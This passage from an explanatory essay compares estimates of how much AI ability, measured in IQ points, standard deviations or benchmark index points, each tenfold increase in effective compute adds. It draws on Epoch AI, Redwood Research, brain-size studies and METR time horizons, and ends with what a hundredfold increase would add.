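Using the index leads to a similar result. At the slopes Epoch AI reports, a model needs to gain about 21 index points to go from 10 to 90 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 55 index points to do so on WeirdML. If going from 10 to 90 percent equals 50 IQ points, then the 9 index points from a tenfold increase in compute equal 22 IQ points based on ARC-AGI and 8 based on WeirdML. So even under the argument's central assumption, the result depends on the benchmark, and both figures are well below 50.

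Actual test scores have risen more slowly too. On Tracking AI's unpublished test, the best models went from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, a gain of 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so this is also the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Defenders of the higher rate treat this as a lower bound, because some questions that are easy for people are hard for models and hold down the total until models have mastered every kind of question. That may be true, but a human IQ is also a total over easy and hard questions, and a model gets no credit for the score it would have if its abilities were more even.

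Two Claude models released in the summer of 2026 offer another test. Claude Opus 5 scored 130 on the unpublished questions and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If it also has 2.5 times as many weights and was trained on 2.5 times as much text, it took about 6 times as much compute to train. At 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap should be 40 points, but it was 17. However, companies often train their smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the smaller ones better than their size would suggest.

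Even at this generous rate, enormous IQs are out of reach. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900/50 = 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute and about nine orders of magnitude more training text, since text should grow with the square root of compute. Ordinary chips can become perhaps five orders of magnitude more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. If better algorithms supplied another five, the remaining eight would have to come from more chips and more power, and data centers already use about 1 percent of the world's electricity. Son's millionfold increase in transistors would add 300 points if all of it became effective compute. An IQ of 10,000 would take 198 orders of magnitude.

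### Redwood Research's 1.2 standard deviations

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a lower rate. It estimates that once AI systems match the best human professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with ability about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) higher. It describes the ability gain as a bit above 1 SD, "with huge error bars".

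The main evidence comes from exams that people also take, because a model's percentile among human test-takers can be converted into SDs. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gains were:

| Exam | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics (college admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced high-school course) | 1.9 |

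The average is 1.2 SDs. Redwood Research estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute, so the rate is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude. OpenAI's reasoning models roughly fit this rate. From o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, compute for reinforcement learning grew perhaps tenfold, and results in programming contests and on the AIME mathematics contest rose by about one SD.

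The rate is higher in Go, at roughly 4 SDs per order of magnitude of compute. During one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of about 2,400, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player, after 15 hours, and 4,000, somewhat above the best human player, after 40. It therefore gained about 1.9 SDs with less than three times the compute. Redwood Research gives this little weight, because progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. It also suspects that the rate would be closer to 1 SD per order of magnitude if the program could not search ahead during play.

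The highest estimate is based on human brain size. It assumes that people whose brains are one SD larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. One SD of brain volume is about 12 percent, and because 1.12<sup>20</sup> is about 10, a tenfold larger brain would be about 20 SDs above average. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 6 SDs of IQ. If a tenfold larger brain is instead equivalent to a model with ten times the weights trained on ten times the text, training compute rises a hundredfold, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Redwood Research raises its figure slightly because of this estimate but relies mainly on the exams.

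GPT-4's exam results show how it compares with the people who take the exams, and Redwood Research uses them to measure skill within a profession in SDs. In a field of 2 million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone 5 SDs above it is about the best. Redwood Research doesn't convert SDs into IQ points, which would make 1.2 SDs equal to 1.2 × 15 = 18 points. Skill at a job and IQ are only partly related among people. If their correlation were 0.5, people 1.2 SDs better at their work would have IQs only 9 points higher on average. Nobody has measured the relation for a model.

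### Why people with similar brains differ so much

The brain-size estimate is less reliable than its arithmetic suggests. In 2022 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 people and found that most reasonable methods gave a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s, while the most extreme choices of method gave 0.10 and 0.37. With a correlation of 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in IQ, and the estimated IQ gain from a tenfold larger brain drops from 6 SDs to 5. Some of the correlation may not be due to size, since aging, for example, shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways. The calculation also extrapolates a weak trend far beyond the data, because nobody has a brain anywhere near 20 SDs above average in size.

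With a correlation of 0.25 between brain size and IQ, people with an IQ of 130 have brains only about 12 percent larger, on average, than people with an IQ of 70. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, that 60-point gap should take 16 times as much compute, and at 18 points per tenfold increase, more than 2,000 times as much. The 2022 essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that human brain volume naturally varies by less than a factor of two. If human intelligence followed the scaling laws of language models, with brain size in place of the number of weights, people should be almost equally intelligent.

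The essay considers four explanations:

- Small improvements in prediction may make many more tasks possible, so people could be nearly equal by a measure like loss and still differ greatly in what they can do.
- The differences may be small but look large to us, because test designers leave out tasks that everyone can do and tasks that nobody can.
- Everyone carries slightly harmful mutations, which may make signals in the brain noisier. Noise would do most damage to long chains of thought and less to tasks like recognizing objects.
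- Some brains may have a better design, and so get more out of the same number of neurons.

The essay favors a mixture of the first and third, with some help from the second. It presents the fourth as doubtful because large differences in design should show up in brain scans. Readers suggested smaller differences that a scan could miss, such as how quickly connections change during learning. These are more like the settings of a training run than the size of a model. Another reader suggested that interests matter, since a child who thinks about shapes all day gets far more practice with them.

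Most of the brain handles vision, movement and other work that IQ tests hardly touch, so the part that does abstract reasoning could vary much more between people than the whole brain does. This is a possible defense of an exchange rate between compute and human IQ, but a sixteenfold difference would still be extraordinary, and none of these studies measured one.

People probably differ in IQ mainly for reasons other than how much computation their brains perform. The closest equivalents of those reasons in a language model would be better algorithms, better data or fewer faults. The gap between an average person and a brilliant one is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger computer would improve a model.

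### Whether an IQ point has a fixed size

An exchange rate between dollars and euros works because every euro is worth the same. Lewis argues that no scale of intelligence, for people or for AI, has equal units like this. The step from 85 to 100 on the IQ scale equals the step from 130 to 145 because scores are defined to fit a bell curve, not because anyone has found that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence.

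The same problem affects Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI writes that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Lewis replies that the step sizes come from Epoch AI's assumed S-shaped curve, on which going from 50 to 88 percent on a benchmark counts for twice as much as going from 27 to 50 percent. Other curves can fit the data about equally well and would give different step sizes. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects the small gaps between particular models, not the broad trend. A ranking of the models correlates at about 0.97 with their index scores.

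The choice of scale can also greatly change how large an advance appears. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 719. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same update is a gain of 5 points, about four months of progress at the recent pace.

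Lewis's argument does little to undermine rankings of models. But a fixed number of IQ points per tenfold increase in computing power makes sense only if points are the same size across the whole range. This assumption matters most when the rate is extended far above the range of human scores.

### What a hundredfold increase would add

A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, so each rate simply doubles:

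| Basis of the rate | Per tenfold increase in effective compute | For a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of benchmark and IQ-question curves | 50 IQ points (25 to 100) | 100 (50 to 200) |
| Redwood Research, with its SDs read as IQ | 18 IQ points | 36 |
| Tracking AI's unpublished test | 15 to 20 IQ points | 30 to 40 |
| Altman's remark | 14 IQ points | 28 |
| Llama models on Epoch AI's index | 9 index points | 18 |

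The lower IQ figures are close together, but they don't independently confirm each other. Altman's was a guess, Redwood Research's can be converted to IQ only with an unsupported step, and both yearly rates depend on the same rough estimate of how fast effective compute grows.

The first two rows give very different scores for a model that starts at 100. About one person in 120 scores 136 or higher, while no existing test could confirm a score of 200.

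The imaginary company gets the full gain at either rate only if the whole hundredfold increase becomes effective training compute. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of compute, training on half of the 4,000 nodes lowers the gain only from 36 points to 31 at the lower rate, and from 100 to 85 at the higher one.

The new model has ten times as many weights, so it would also need about ten times as much computation per token. The 4,000 nodes could therefore run only about ten times as many copies of it as the 40 nodes ran of the old model. That is close to Redwood Research's estimate of nine times as many copies for a hundredfold increase.

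If the company forecasts time horizons, it can check the forecast without an IQ test. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.85. By their formula, each tenfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 17 times as long. After a hundredfold increase, a model that had succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour would succeed half the time on tasks that take about two working days. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the formula comes from models released up to 2025 and the estimated return on compute comes only from the Llama families.
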